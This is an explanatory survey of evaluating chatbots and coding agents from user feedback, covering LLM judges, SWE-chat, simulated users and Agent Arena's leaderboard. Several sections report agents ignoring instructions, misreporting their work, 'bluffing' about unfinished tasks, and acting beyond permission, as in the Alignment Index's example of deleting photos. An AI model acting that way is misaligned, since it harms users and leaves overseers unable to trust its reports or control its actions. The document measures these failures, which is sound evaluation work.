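The large model could find most planted errors without help, so the complaint added only nine points, compared with 19 on real chats. Telling the small model only that something was wrong still helped it fix about ten percentage points more of the errors than no feedback did. The large model gained about three points from the same hint.

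### What the judge missed

Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared the two revisions of each answer directly, this time without seeing the complaint. On real chats, it rated the large model's revision made without the feedback as better in 55% of cases, the one made with the feedback as better in 33%, and the rest as ties. The results for the small model were similar. From an ordinary evaluation, one would have concluded that reading the user's complaint made the answers worse.

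It can be reasonable to prefer a revision made without feedback, for example when both versions fix the problem but that one is clearer. So the researchers looked only at cases where the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem and the other had not.

| Only the revision with feedback fixed it | Cases | Judge preferred that revision |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 205 | 54.6% |
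| Planted errors, small model | 574 | 80.8% |
| Real chats, large model | 215 | 34% |
| Real chats, small model | 274 | 54% |

The judge could detect the planted errors when nothing else differed between two answers, choosing the original over the damaged version at least 96% of the time. It made mistakes when the answers also differed in other ways. Revisions made without feedback contained more changes to tone, length and layout, while those made with feedback contained more changes to facts and logic. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that polished presentation swayed the judge.

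They also suspect that a model judges poorly when it can't solve the problem itself. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge the small model's revisions. It chose the correct one 88% of the time when it had been able to fix the same error unaided, and 72% when it had needed the complaint. Qwen3-8B, judging its own revisions, was right 68% of the time, compared with 81% for the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. If this pattern holds generally, LLM judges are least reliable on the faults a company most needs users to report, since a judge could find the others without a complaint.

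### How far the reply settles the matter

The planted errors provide fairly strong evidence, because the automatic check of fixes agreed well with human annotation (kappa 0.81). Feedback clearly helped in that setting, and the judge missed a good number of real corrections.

The results for the real chats are much less certain. The kappa was 0.24, based on 63 cases, so the group in which "only the revision with feedback fixed it" must contain many mistakes. Random mistakes alone would not explain the judge's choices for the large model, because they would pull the result towards an even split, and the judge chose the revision without feedback almost twice as often, by 63% to 34%. The judge evidently preferred those revisions, but it is unclear how often it was wrong to do so. Human annotators never made the same comparison because the researchers found it too difficult for them. The answers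 were long, and many required specialist knowledge.

The test of whether a problem was fixed also favours feedback somewhat. A model checks whether the revision addresses the user's complaint, so a revision written in response to that complaint is bound to do well. Following the complaint counts as a success even if the user was mistaken. Tests with planted errors avoid this problem because the complaint is correct by design.

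Gemini models planted the errors, wrote the complaints, made many of the revisions, checked the fixes and compared the answers. The finding that an LLM judge can't be trusted depends on a second LLM judge, with a different prompt, being right. Human checks support the second judge's verdicts on planted errors but provide little support for its verdicts on real chats.

The relevance filter kept only 47.9% of the real complaints. A human annotator agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions. The New York University study used negative feedback without such a filter, so the two teams tested different things. It may well be true that a typical complaint is noisy and that the more general half of complaints is valuable.

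The reply also explains only part of the earlier result. Its judge compared the answers without seeing the complaint, much like the reward model in the "feedback hidden" columns, where replies using feedback won 19% and 9% of the time. But in the other columns the reward model could see the complaint, and replies using feedback still had no advantage. The losses on WildBench are even harder to attribute to a judge that ignored users' complaints, because the trained models were answering new requests that nobody had objected to yet.

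A judge that compares two versions of a chatbot should be shown what the user said next, or a separate check should test whether each version fixes the problem the user reported. Otherwise the judge may prefer the tidier version even if users would still have the same complaint. But the judge should not treat every remark as an instruction, or it will reward compliance with improper requests, which also distorts users' praise.

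Before the reply appeared, two other attempts to train models on such messages had met the same difficulty. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a model rewrote replies in line with users' follow-up messages and then learned to prefer the rewrites. Without a quality filter, this raised scores by only 2.5 points on a test imitating real users and 3.3 on standard benchmarks. When reward models were used to filter out poor examples, the gains were 23.4 and 17.7 points, so much of the benefit depended on how those models judged quality. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method without rewrites. It compares the probability the model gives each word of a reply before and after seeing the user's next message, then trains the model away from words that became less likely. On 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, this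 raised the win rate of Qwen3-8B on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, from 49.3% to 51.9%. An unfiltered WildChat sample of the same size raised it only to 50.7%, and the model's score on hard technical questions fell slightly. The researchers warn that users may also reward evasive or rule-breaking replies, and that the method alone can't tell such encouragement from honest feedback.

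## SWE-chat: what developers' objections say about coding agents

Chat logs show what people wrote about an answer but rarely what they did with it. Coding agents leave evidence of both, because a developer who accepts an agent's code saves it in the project. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects this evidence from open-source projects. Its September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects, with over 229,000 user prompts.

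The developers had all installed Entire, an open-source tool that records their sessions with a coding agent. When a developer commits code (saves a set of changes to the project's history), the tool stores the transcript in the project and links it to the commit. It also records whether the agent or the developer wrote each committed line. The researchers search the code-hosting site GitHub for public projects with these records and download those whose licences allow redistribution.

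The sessions in SWE-chat come from 589 early adopters who opted in to a new tool and published their transcripts. About 69% of the sessions involve Anthropic's agent Claude Code, and about 16% come from Entire's own project. The collection includes no private company code. It also lacks most sessions in which the developer threw away everything the agent did, because the tool publishes a transcript only when there is a commit.

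### Labelling the objections

A language model reads each message along with the whole conversation before it and chooses one of four labels. The examples are invented.

| Label | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Redirects the agent, adds missing information or changes the request | "Use the test server, not the live one" |
| Rejection | Refuses or undoes the work without proposing an alternative | "Put it back how it was" |
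| Failure report | Reports that the result doesn't work | "The page still won't load" |
| No pushback | Moves on, asks a question or builds on the work | "Good, now add a search box" |

Unlike the five feedback types used for chat logs, this scheme has no label for praise. Interruptions, where the developer stops the agent mid-task, don't need a label because the log records them directly.

To check the labels, two of the researchers independently labelled 90 messages. They chose the same label for 89% of them (kappa 0.83) and agreed on whether a message was pushback at all for 94% (kappa 0.89). They then resolved their disagreements and added ten messages they had labelled together, for a total of 100 reference labels for testing language models.

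GPT-5.4 did best, labeling 74% of messages correctly and getting whether a message contained pushback right for 83%. The researchers instead chose Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that scored 67% and 79%. It was much cheaper to run, which matters when every message comes with a long transcript.

The chosen model therefore misjudges whether a message is pushback about one time in five. If its false alarms and misses balance, the overall rate will still be about right. A measured rate of 46% would mean a true rate of about 25% if every mistake were a false alarm, or about 67% if every mistake were a miss. Some false alarms probably come from an instruction to lean towards pushback in doubtful cases when a message contains words like "wrong" or "broken", since a developer may use those words about a fault that was there before the agent started.

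In the Claude Code sessions, developers pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%. The pushback rate varied with the type of work and reached 74% for one group of requests about user interfaces. An agent used mainly for interfaces could therefore look worse than an equally good one used for other work.

### Three measures that disagree

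The agents look much better when judged by success scores for sessions in the same collection than by the pushback rate, which is near one half and suggests that they do badly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each session and scored its success from 0 to 100. The average score was 73.2, and 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50.

The researchers also measured how much of the agents' code the developers kept. A program replayed every change an agent made to a file, tagged the lines the agent wrote and checked which of them were in the commit. Overall, 59.4% of the agents' lines were in the commits. Developers deleted about 30%, and the agents replaced about 8%. The researchers checked 100 of the deletions by hand, and in 92 cases the code did not reappear in the commit in any form.

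An invented session shows how the three measures can diverge.

| Developer's message | Label | Lines the agent adds | Its own lines it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Add a date filter to the report page" | No pushback | 100 | 0 |
| "Use the date library we already have" | Correction | 20 | 30 |
| "The end date is off by one" | Failure report | 5 | 5 |
| "Works now, commit it" | No pushback | 0 | 0 |

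The developer is satisfied, even though half of the messages are pushback. Of the 125 lines the agent wrote, 90 (72%) reached the commit. The success score would probably be 80 or more, since the developer got everything they asked for.

The disagreement comes partly from timing. Pushback reflects trouble during the session, while the success score depends mainly on how the session turned out. The scoring instructions give extra weight to the end of the session and treat moving on to a new task as a good sign. They also require a lower score if the user had to keep correcting the agent, so the score depends partly on pushback, and the two would probably disagree more if it didn't.

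The measures also cover different sets of sessions. The pushback rate comes only from Claude Code sessions. The code figure leaves out the quarter of sessions in which the developer wrote all the committed code, although an agent may have been very helpful in those sessions by explaining code or finding a bug. It also covers only the 47.7% of all sessions that the researchers could clearly match to a commit.

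The success score is imprecise. When two people scored 90 sessions, they ranked them similarly (a rank correlation of 0.76) but often gave different scores, with an agreement of 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Still, the human scores averaged 78.3, so people also judged most of the sessions fairly successful.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Between the April and September versions, the share of agents' code that reached a commit rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. This could mean the agents improved, but pushback seems to have risen too, from the 41% that *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) quotes from the April version. The number of projects more than tripled between the two versions, and different developers, tasks and agents could explain both changes.

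### Demanding developers and changes of mind

Developers can object even when the agent hasn't failed. Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort sessions by how the user behaved. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and high standards and makes precise technical corrections. A "mind changer" changes the goal partway through. In one session, a developer first wanted to hide a command and then decided to remove it.

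The labelling instructions count a change of direction as a correction, so an agent that did exactly as asked can still receive pushback. Expert nitpickers may also reject work that another developer would accept, so an agent popular with experts could have a higher pushback rate than a worse agent popular with beginners. About three quarters of a typical user's sessions match that user's most common type, so comparing agents used by the same person would remove much of this effect.

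Tang and colleagues tried to isolate the objections that reflect a real breakdown. They had GPT-5.4 review 20,574 sessions, including those in the April version of SWE-chat, and describe each case in which an agent had departed from what the developer asked for or meant. GPT-5.4 then checked in a second pass whether the conversation supported each description, and only 53.9% passed. In a sample of the rejected descriptions, the model had often applied its own standard of good behaviour when the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction, or had described a fault that wasn't in the log. Two experts judged 93% of a sample of the cases that passed to be correct.

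Tang and colleagues' 16,118 surviving cases come to about 0.8 per session, while SWE-chat's figures imply nearly six pushback messages. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because one case can involve several messages and many of their sessions were much shorter than SWE-chat's. But the gap is large enough to suggest that much pushback is ordinary steering.

The surviving cases are more useful than a rate because they show what went wrong. A case could have more than one label.

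| What the agent did | All cases | In code editors | In the terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38% | 32% | 49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% | 28% | 24% |
| Misreported its own work | 23% | 20% | 27% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% | 23% | 8% |

Ignored instructions were more common than faulty code, which is what benchmarks mostly test for. In 44% of the cases where the agent misread the request, the developer was partly at fault for leaving out something important. The rate of breakdowns fell over time, but ignored instructions and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them.

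Repeating an instruction doesn't reliably solve the problem. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) took recurring preferences, such as cleaning up temporary files, from one developer's past corrections and tested whether six models met them on new tasks. The models met 31.6% of the preferences without being told about them, and only 55.0% when given the full list.

### When developers look less closely

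Developers can object only to faults they notice. In 41% of SWE-chat sessions, the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, a practice known as vibe coding. Judged by the share of their lines that developers kept, agents did better in these sessions (65.0%) than in sessions where the developer and the agent both wrote code (55.9%).

Baumann and colleagues caution that developers may have checked the code less carefully. A security scan supports this explanation. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 suspected vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when the developer and agent both wrote code and 0.12 when the developer wrote it all. However, the scanner's findings vary in seriousness, and the kinds of project may differ between the groups. The definition of vibe coding also affects the comparison, since a session no longer counts as vibe coding if the developer rewrites more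 than a few of the agent's lines.

Developers pushed back about as often when vibe coding as they did otherwise, so they were not passive. But they may have been reacting to what they could see on the screen, and insecure code can still produce a page that looks right.

Developers raise some objections only because they checked the agent's work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examines messages from sessions in which a developer challenged the agent's account of its own work. About 40% of the messages expressed dissatisfaction, against 18% in a comparison sample. The rate was still 31% without the first challenges. Some of these developers had rerun a build or a test and reported exactly what still failed. If they had trusted the agent's report, they would have objected less often even though the work had just as many faults.

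### The sessions that nobody published

The missing abandoned sessions probably make the agents look better than they are. Baumann and colleagues estimate how much by assuming that a share *a* of all sessions ended this way and that each deserved a success score of zero:

mean for all sessions = (1 − a) × 73.2 + a × 0

| Share of sessions abandoned | Mean success score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 73.2 |
| 10% | 65.9 |
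| 20% | 58.6 |
| 30% | 51.2 |

These are scenarios, because nobody knows the real share of abandoned sessions. Zero is also a harsh score for them, since a developer may learn something from a session and then write the code by hand. If a fifth of sessions were abandoned and scored 20 points on average instead of zero, the mean would be 62.6 rather than 58.6.

The share of code reaching a commit would also fall, from 59.4% to about 47.5% if abandoned sessions made up a fifth of the total and produced as much code per session as the others. Pushback could rise or fall, because some developers complain repeatedly before giving up and others leave without complaining.

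Missing sessions can also reverse a comparison between agents. Suppose agent A averages 75 in the published sessions but developers abandon 20% of its sessions, while agent B averages 70 and they abandon 5%. If abandoned sessions count as zero, A scores 60 and B scores 66.5. A company that runs its own agent can avoid much of this problem by recording every session, whether or not it leads to a commit.

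### Replaying sessions with simulated users

SWE-chat can't easily show which agent is better, because each agent has different users and tasks. Researchers have therefore tried to give several agents the same recorded task. They use a language model to play the developer, because an old message such as "you committed that too early" makes no sense if the new agent hasn't committed anything.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, rebuilt 109 tasks from 11,260 real sessions, 48 of them from SWE-chat. The agent gets the original code and the developer's first request. After each of the agent's turns, the simulated user either stays silent or sends a message, following notes on what the real developer wanted and when they spoke up. Another program then labels the messages to calculate a score:

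User Correction = corrections + 0.2 × nudges

A correction states that the work is wrong or incomplete, while a nudge only hints at it. Two corrections and one nudge give a score of 2.2. The table shows the average score per task for each of seven models and the share of its attempts that met at least 85% of a weighted list of goals.

| Model | Successful attempts | User Correction |
|---|---|---|
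| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 2.17 |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.92, so models that succeeded more often generally needed less correction. The pattern is much weaker in the middle of the table, where both GLM models needed slightly less correction than two models with higher success rates. Some correlation is expected because the goals and the simulated user's notes come from the same recorded session. An agent that misses a requirement scores lower and also gives the simulated user a reason to complain.

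When Wu and colleagues asked four people to tell real users from simulated ones, the four mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This shows that the simulated messages are convincing, but not that the real developer would have sent them to a different agent. The simulated user also can't interrupt the agent, edit files or look at the screen.

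Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, tested whether simulated users react sensibly when an agent behaves differently. They replayed 89 sessions with two versions of an agent. One had instructions to repeat the actions that the real developer had objected to, and the other had instructions to avoid them. Each replay got a score that rewards success with few messages:

score = share of goals met × (real user's follow-up messages + 1) / (simulated user's follow-up messages + 1)

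If the real developer sent three follow-ups and the simulated one sent one, an agent that met 80% of the goals would score 0.8 × 4/2 = 1.6. The version that avoided the known mistakes should usually win, but with SWE-Together's simulated user it won 55.6% of the time, which could easily be chance. When the agent left the recorded path, that simulated user mostly accepted the work or told the agent to continue, because none of its notes applied. A low User Correction score may therefore sometimes mean that the agent did something the notes did not cover.

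Kim and colleagues built their own simulated user from the developer's goals, the criteria for meeting them and the circumstances that prompted each request. In tests with this simulated user, the version that avoided known mistakes won 66.3% of the time. That is clearly better than chance, but avoiding those mistakes brought no advantage in about a third of cases.

Zhou and colleagues tested the simulated user in TellOnce more directly against real people, using 790 moments from the work of five AI researchers. The researchers had corrected the agent at 357 of those moments. The simulated user objected at 95% of those 357 and stayed silent at 94% of the rest, but its objection matched the preference behind the real correction only 67% of the time.

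Corrections made up 45% of the test moments. If they made up only 10%, the simulated user's precision would fall from 86% to about 64%. The five researchers were also separate from the invented users in the main experiments, so the test doesn't show that those users were realistic.

*PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives each simulated user a background and particular needs. One is a shop owner who can't install software, and another is a student who wants an explanation of each repair. To pass, an agent must complete the coding task and meet the user's requirements. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, did both in 48% of 100 tasks. In a larger set of runs, 20.5% of those that passed the coding tests failed the user's requirements, and an ordinary benchmark would miss these failures.

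Wang and colleagues warn that meeting these requirements is not the same as observed human satisfaction, and that the link between the two must be tested separately with real people. They contrast their method with the live platform Agent Arena, whose measure of steerability counts corrections from actual users.

One case shows why the number of messages can mislead. An agent had fixed the fault and its tests passed, but the simulated user saw an empty list of changes and asked for fresh evidence in three messages in a row. The agent rechecked the same files and reran the same tests. It passed in the end, but counting those messages would have penalised it for a problem that may have come from the simulation.

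## Agent Arena: ranking agents by praise, complaints and corrections

In SWE-chat, each agent had its own users and tasks, so researchers turned to simulated developers to compare agents fairly. Agent Arena, a public leaderboard, has instead assigned models to real users at random since 4 June 2026. It belongs to Arena, the company that grew out of Chatbot Arena. Arena's older leaderboards rank models by visitors' votes between two anonymous answers.

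Users of "Agent Mode" on Arena's website describe a task, and Arena randomly picks a model to run the session. The user never learns which one. The model can search the web, write files and run bash commands. Arena (2026) counted 160,480 tasks in one week. About 26% involved writing or debugging code, 11% were research, and Arena classed 7% as chitchat. After the first reply, half of users took back some control over the work and 22% handed over more, so their messages contain plenty of reactions to score.

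### The five original signals

A signal, in Arena's terms, is one behaviour that it can measure in the record of a session. The leaderboard started with five.

| Signal | How Arena scored it in June |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for the task |
| Praise versus complaint | Success if messages with praise outnumber messages with complaints |
| Steerability | After a correction, success if the user accepts the fix, failure if the user rejects it or gives up |
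| Bash recovery | How many more commands the agent needs after its own mistake makes one fail |
| Tool hallucination | Failure if the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist |

Only praise versus complaint and steerability depend on what users write. For praise versus complaint, Arena looks for explicit remarks such as "looks great" or "this is broken" and compares the totals for each task. Suppose an agent builds a household budget and the user writes, "This is broken, every total is zero." After a repair, the user writes "looks great" and later "perfect, thank you". With two remarks of praise and one complaint, the task counts as a success. That seems right here, but the rule ignores how serious a complaint is, so the task would still count as a success if the complaint had been "you deleted last year's budget".

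A more serious problem is that Arena's June post doesn't specify whether a task with neither praise nor complaint counts as a failure or is left out of the calculation. The choice can reverse a ranking, as in the following example with invented numbers.

| Per 1,000 tasks | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| More praise than complaints | 40 | 60 |
| More complaints than praise | 40 | 120 |
| Neither | 920 | 820 |
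| **Score if the last group drops out** | **50%** | **33%** |
| **Score if the last group counts as failures** | **4%** | **6%** |

Agent B's users simply say more, both good and bad. That helps B if silence counts as failure.

### How the signals changed

The original steerability score covered only replies to corrections, so a model got no credit for doing the job properly the first time. Arena later corrected this flaw. Suppose agents A and B write 100 replies each. Users correct 10 of A's replies, and A's next reply satisfies them 6 times. They correct 40 of B's, and B's next reply satisfies them 30 times. The original June rule gives A 60% and B 75%, although users corrected B four times as often.

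Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records a new method from 30 September, which scores every reply Arena can judge. If a corrected reply simply counts as a failure, A now gets 90% and B 60%. The real calculation also gives more weight to repeated corrections than to one the agent resolves immediately. The new score is fairer, but it no longer measures only how well an agent takes correction.

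Bash recovery had a similar flaw, since it covered only sessions in which a command had failed. On 12 October Arena renamed it Bash Reliability and began counting failures per command. An LLM judge now decides whether a command failed because of the agent's own mistake. It replaced fixed rules that had sometimes flagged empty searches as errors and missed real errors.

By 18 November the overall score was the plain average of four signals: Task Completion (the new name for confirmed success), Praise vs Complaint, Steerability and Bash Reliability. Tool hallucination no longer counted. On its help page of that date, Arena describes steerability as whether "the very next response" after a correction succeeds, meaning the user accepts it, builds on it or redirects the agent.

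This description seems to conflict with the September change because it again covers only replies to corrections. The help page is probably out of date on this point, since its entry for Bash Reliability also still describes counting retries, which Arena had abandoned five weeks earlier.

Arena also chose to count a redirection as success, which other researchers might not do. If a user responds to a repair with "fine, but do the phone version instead", Arena would probably count the repair as successful, while the same message would probably be pushback under SWE-chat's labels. Arena's steerability score and SWE-chat's pushback rate therefore can't be converted into each other.

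### Estimating a model's effect

Arena turns each signal into a score by comparing a model with a baseline, a mix in which every model is equally likely. For model m, the effect is:

τ(m) = E[Y | m] − E[Y]

Y is the outcome of a session on one signal, for example 1 for success and 0 for failure. E[Y | m] is the expected outcome when model m runs the session, and E[Y] is the expected outcome under the baseline mix. Because Arena assigns models at random, the sessions run by m should resemble those run by other models, so their average outcome is a fair estimate of what the average would have been if m had run every session.

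Arena doesn't have to give every model the same number of sessions, so the calculation uses weights. Arena estimates the effect as:

τ̂(m) = (Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ, over sessions run by m) − (Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ, over all sessions)

wᵢ = qᵢ / pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of Arena assigning session i the model it got, and qᵢ is that model's share of the baseline mix. The more often Arena assigns a model, the less weight each of that model's sessions gets.

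In an invented example with three models and 400 sessions, Arena assigns model A to 200 sessions and models B and C to 100 each. Each model has a one-third share in the baseline, so A's weight is 1/3 ÷ 1/2 = 2/3, and B and C each have a weight of 1/3 ÷ 1/4 = 4/3.

| Model | Sessions | Successes | Weight | Weighted sessions | Weighted successes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 120 (60%) | 2/3 | 133.3 | 80.0 | +10 points |
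| B | 100 | 50 (50%) | 4/3 | 133.3 | 66.7 | 0 |
| C | 100 | 40 (40%) | 4/3 | 133.3 | 53.3 | −10 points |
| All | 400 | 210 (52.5%) | | 400 | 200 (50%) | |

Without weights, the average would be 52.5%, because the strongest model ran half of the sessions, and the effects would be +7.5, −2.5 and −12.5. The weights change the zero point but not the order of the models or the gaps between them.

Weighting can change the ranking when the probability of assigning a session to each model varies over time. Suppose two equally good models split 300 sessions in an easy week, when 60% of tasks succeed, and another 300 in a hard week, when 40% do. If one model gets 200 sessions in the easy week and 100 in the hard week, its raw success rate is 53%. The other model gets 100 and 200, so its rate is 47%. Weighting makes the two weeks count equally for each model, which brings both rates to 50%.

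The weights can't adjust for the weeks before a model joined, because the model ran no sessions then. So Arena also gives recent sessions more weight than old ones.

### Why a score can fall when the model hasn't changed

Now add a fourth model, D, that succeeds in 70% of sessions. The baseline rises from 50% to 55%.

| Model | Success rate | Effect before D | Effect after D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | +10 | +5 |
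| B | 50% | 0 | −5 |
| C | 40% | −10 | −15 |
| D | 70% | – | +15 |

A's score halves and B's falls from average to below average, though neither model has changed. A weak newcomer would have raised their scores. The original three models stay in the same order, so a ranking on one date is easier to interpret than a change in one model's score.

This happens often on the real leaderboard. The changelog lists 12 models that joined Agent Arena between 2 and 24 October, and Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026) lists another on 2 December. At the launch in June, GPT 5.5 (High) led the 18 entries with +10.7%. On 13 August, Arena listed 49 models, and GPT 5.5 (High) had fallen to +7.73%. Much of that fall probably reflects stronger competition, though new users and tasks may have contributed.

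The baseline also depends on what Arena counts as a model. Arena ranks the same model separately at different effort settings, such as Claude Opus 5 (High) and Claude Opus 5 (Max). If each setting counts separately toward the baseline, a company that enters a strong model at three settings raises the average more than a company that enters it at one.

The order of the top three models in August could easily be chance. They scored +12.19%, +12.01% and +11.95%, and each model had run about 37,000 sessions on average. Even if every session had produced a clear success or failure, the margin of error on a single signal would have been about half a percentage point either way. Averaging several signals narrows that margin, but sessions without feedback widen it.

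### The November standings

Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covers only coding and uses a new scale with scores of around 1,000 to 1,500. On 22 November it ranked 69 models using 1,064,228 sessions. The table compares the overall index with the part that depends on users' clicks.

| Model | Index | Rank | Task Completion | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,487 | 1 | 1,338 | 2 |
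| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 1,380 | 2 | 1,334 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) | 1,329 | 3 | 1,346 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh), preliminary | 1,327 | 4 | 1,303 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1,315 | 5 | 1,276 | 8 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | 1,313 | 6 | 1,277 | 7 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1,291 | 7 | 1,293 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | 1,279 | 8 | 1,298 | 5 |

Claude Fable 5.2 is 158 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 overall but 8 points behind it on Task Completion, so Fable's users were no more likely to confirm that a task was done. If the index is a plain average of the four signals on this scale, Fable must lead by an average of about 213 points on praise, steerability and bash use. Its users may have had an easier time completing their tasks, or they may just have said nicer things while working.

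Equal weights also don't give the signals equal influence. A signal affects the ranking more when the models' scores on it differ widely. The top three models score close together on Task Completion, for example, so it has less effect on their order. Bash Reliability counts for a quarter of the overall score, although only 41% of the sessions in the June sample ran bash, and it is close to irrelevant for someone who wants help with a letter.

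The index doesn't include cost either. A typical coding task with Fable 5.2 took an hour and cost $33.11, compared with $8.38 for Sonnet 5.5. GPT-6.1 Terra (Medium) scored 1,190 and cost 22 cents a task. Arena's site is free for individuals, so users don't consider price when they praise or complain, and a company that has to pay may well prefer a different model.

### What random assignment can't fix

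Random assignment spreads demanding users evenly across the models, which was not possible in SWE-chat. Hiding the model's name also prevents users from judging a model by its brand. These are major advantages over ordinary usage logs for comparing models.

But the estimate measures the model's effect on what users write and click, not on the quality of the work. Suppose two agents each complete 80 of 100 tasks properly and fail at 20, and users praise 24 of the good results from each. Agent A admits its failures, and users complain about 15 of them. Agent B reports every task as complete. Users notice and complain about 5 of its failures, thank it for 5 others and say nothing about the remaining 10.

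| | Agent A (admits failures) | Agent B (hides failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks done properly | 80 | 80 |
| Tasks praised | 24 | 29 |
| Tasks with a complaint | 15 | 5 |
| Praised, as a share of tasks with a comment | 62% | 85% |

These numbers are invented, but real agents do behave this way. When requests had several explicit parts, Arena found that agents covered every part 58% of the time, left one incomplete 34% of the time and dropped one without saying so 8% of the time. It calls presenting unfinished work as complete "bluffing". Random assignment would not correct a bluffing agent's score, because bluffing does cause more praise.

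Random assignment spreads the people who thank everyone about evenly across models, but a model with a warm manner may also draw more thanks from the same people for the same work.

Missing feedback is harder to deal with because the model itself can affect which users leave feedback, as in the OpenHands comparison. The original steerability and bash scores had a similar weakness, since each model's mistakes determined which sessions counted. Arena's autumn changes largely removed this weakness from those two signals, but Task Completion still requires the user to click and Praise vs Complaint still requires a remark.

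Users can also be wrong when they correct an agent. An agent that gives in to a mistaken correction will probably satisfy the user, while one that rightly refuses may get a second objection. Refusals seem to be rare. Corrected agents sounded firm in 26% of cases but declined to make the change in only 2.7%, and said the user was wrong in 1.4%. Steerability is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent would resist a user who is about to make a mistake.

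Arena sometimes changes the model during a session, which complicates the ranking. According to its help page, it may do this when a response is likely to fail and leave the session unusable. Dropping those sessions from the ranking would make unreliable models look better than they are, while counting them toward the original model might give it credit for another model's work.

The biggest gap in the published evidence is the accuracy of the program that detects praise, complaints and corrections, which neither the June post nor the November help page reports. Without separate accuracy figures for each model, nobody can rule out the kind of reversed ranking described for chat logs. Human labels on a sample from each model would settle this, but even 100 labelled complaints per model would mean finding 6,900 complaints across the 69 models.

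LLM judges can also favour particular models. Arena reported on 30 September that they prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. This bias may not carry over to labelling users' complaints, which is a different task from choosing between two answers. It is a more obvious concern for Bash Reliability, where the judge has to interpret what an agent was trying to do.

### The firms on the list are also customers

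Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. Its commercial service, AI Evaluations, started in September 2025 and uses feedback from Arena's community to give model developers and other businesses a detailed performance analysis, according to the Chinese news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026). *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that annualised revenue from the paid service had reached $100 million by June. In October Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. In its announcement, Arena said that the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use, and that it was beginning to take on that role.

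None of this is evidence that Arena has favoured a customer. Replying to critics of its older leaderboard, Arena denied that big labs got preferential treatment in pre-release testing. Random assignment and a published formula also leave less room for favouritism than a panel of judges would.

Arena still has discretion over which signals to use. It said it changed the steerability signal in September partly because the newest frontier models need fewer corrections and the old score did not reflect this. The argument is sound, but the change also helps the newest models from the leading labs. When the bash signal changed in October, many models moved in the ranking. Arena published its reasons both times and promised to release recalculated past scores, which should let outsiders see which models gained.

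Access to Arena's feedback data may help a developer more than any direct favouritism by Arena. On 2 October Arena described training an image model, FLUX.2-dev, on 5 million of its users' votes combined with scores from a written rubric. The model rose to second place on Arena's text-to-image leaderboard. This suggests that a developer with enough of Arena's data can train a model to rank higher on Arena, although votes on pictures differ from remarks to an agent. The gain might come from better images or merely from suiting the tastes of Arena's visitors.

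Arena also has its own product in this market, Max, which sends each job to a model predicted to do well. Arena added Max to Agent Arena on 12 October and advertises it as matching the best models there at 37% lower cost, so the company is using its own leaderboard as evidence for a product it offers.

### The Alignment Index

On 8 October, alongside the funding announcement, Arena introduced a separate ranking for failures that users may not notice. The Arena Alignment Index compares 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions. It counts three kinds of failure:

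- **Unauthorized action:** the agent goes beyond what the user requested or permitted.
- **False attribution:** the agent attributes something to the user that the evidence contradicts.
- **Deceptive completion:** the agent claims that a task is complete when it isn't.

Each definition compares what the agent did or said with the rest of the session's record. Suppose a user writes, "Sort my photos into folders by year. Don't delete anything."

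| What the agent does | What it conflicts with | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a command that deletes 40 duplicate photos | The user's instruction not to delete anything | Unauthorized action |
| Writes, "I removed the duplicates, as you asked" | The user's messages, which contain no such request | False attribution |
| Writes, "All your photos are now sorted" | The log, in which it moved only half of them | Deceptive completion |

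The user might well answer "great, thanks" and click "approve". The session would count as a success on both Task Completion and Praise vs Complaint, and only a check of the record would reveal the three failures. The Alignment Index therefore usefully complements the main ranking, where an agent can gain from a false report that the user believes.

Some cases are much easier to detect than others. The log shows whether an agent ran a test it claims to have run, but checking its claim that a market report covers every major competitor may require someone who knows the market. Whether an agent had permission is also often a matter of interpretation. An agent that deletes temporary files it created has probably done nothing wrong, even if the user never mentioned them. The labeller has to decide what counts as permitted, and a strict reading would penalise agents that take more initiative.

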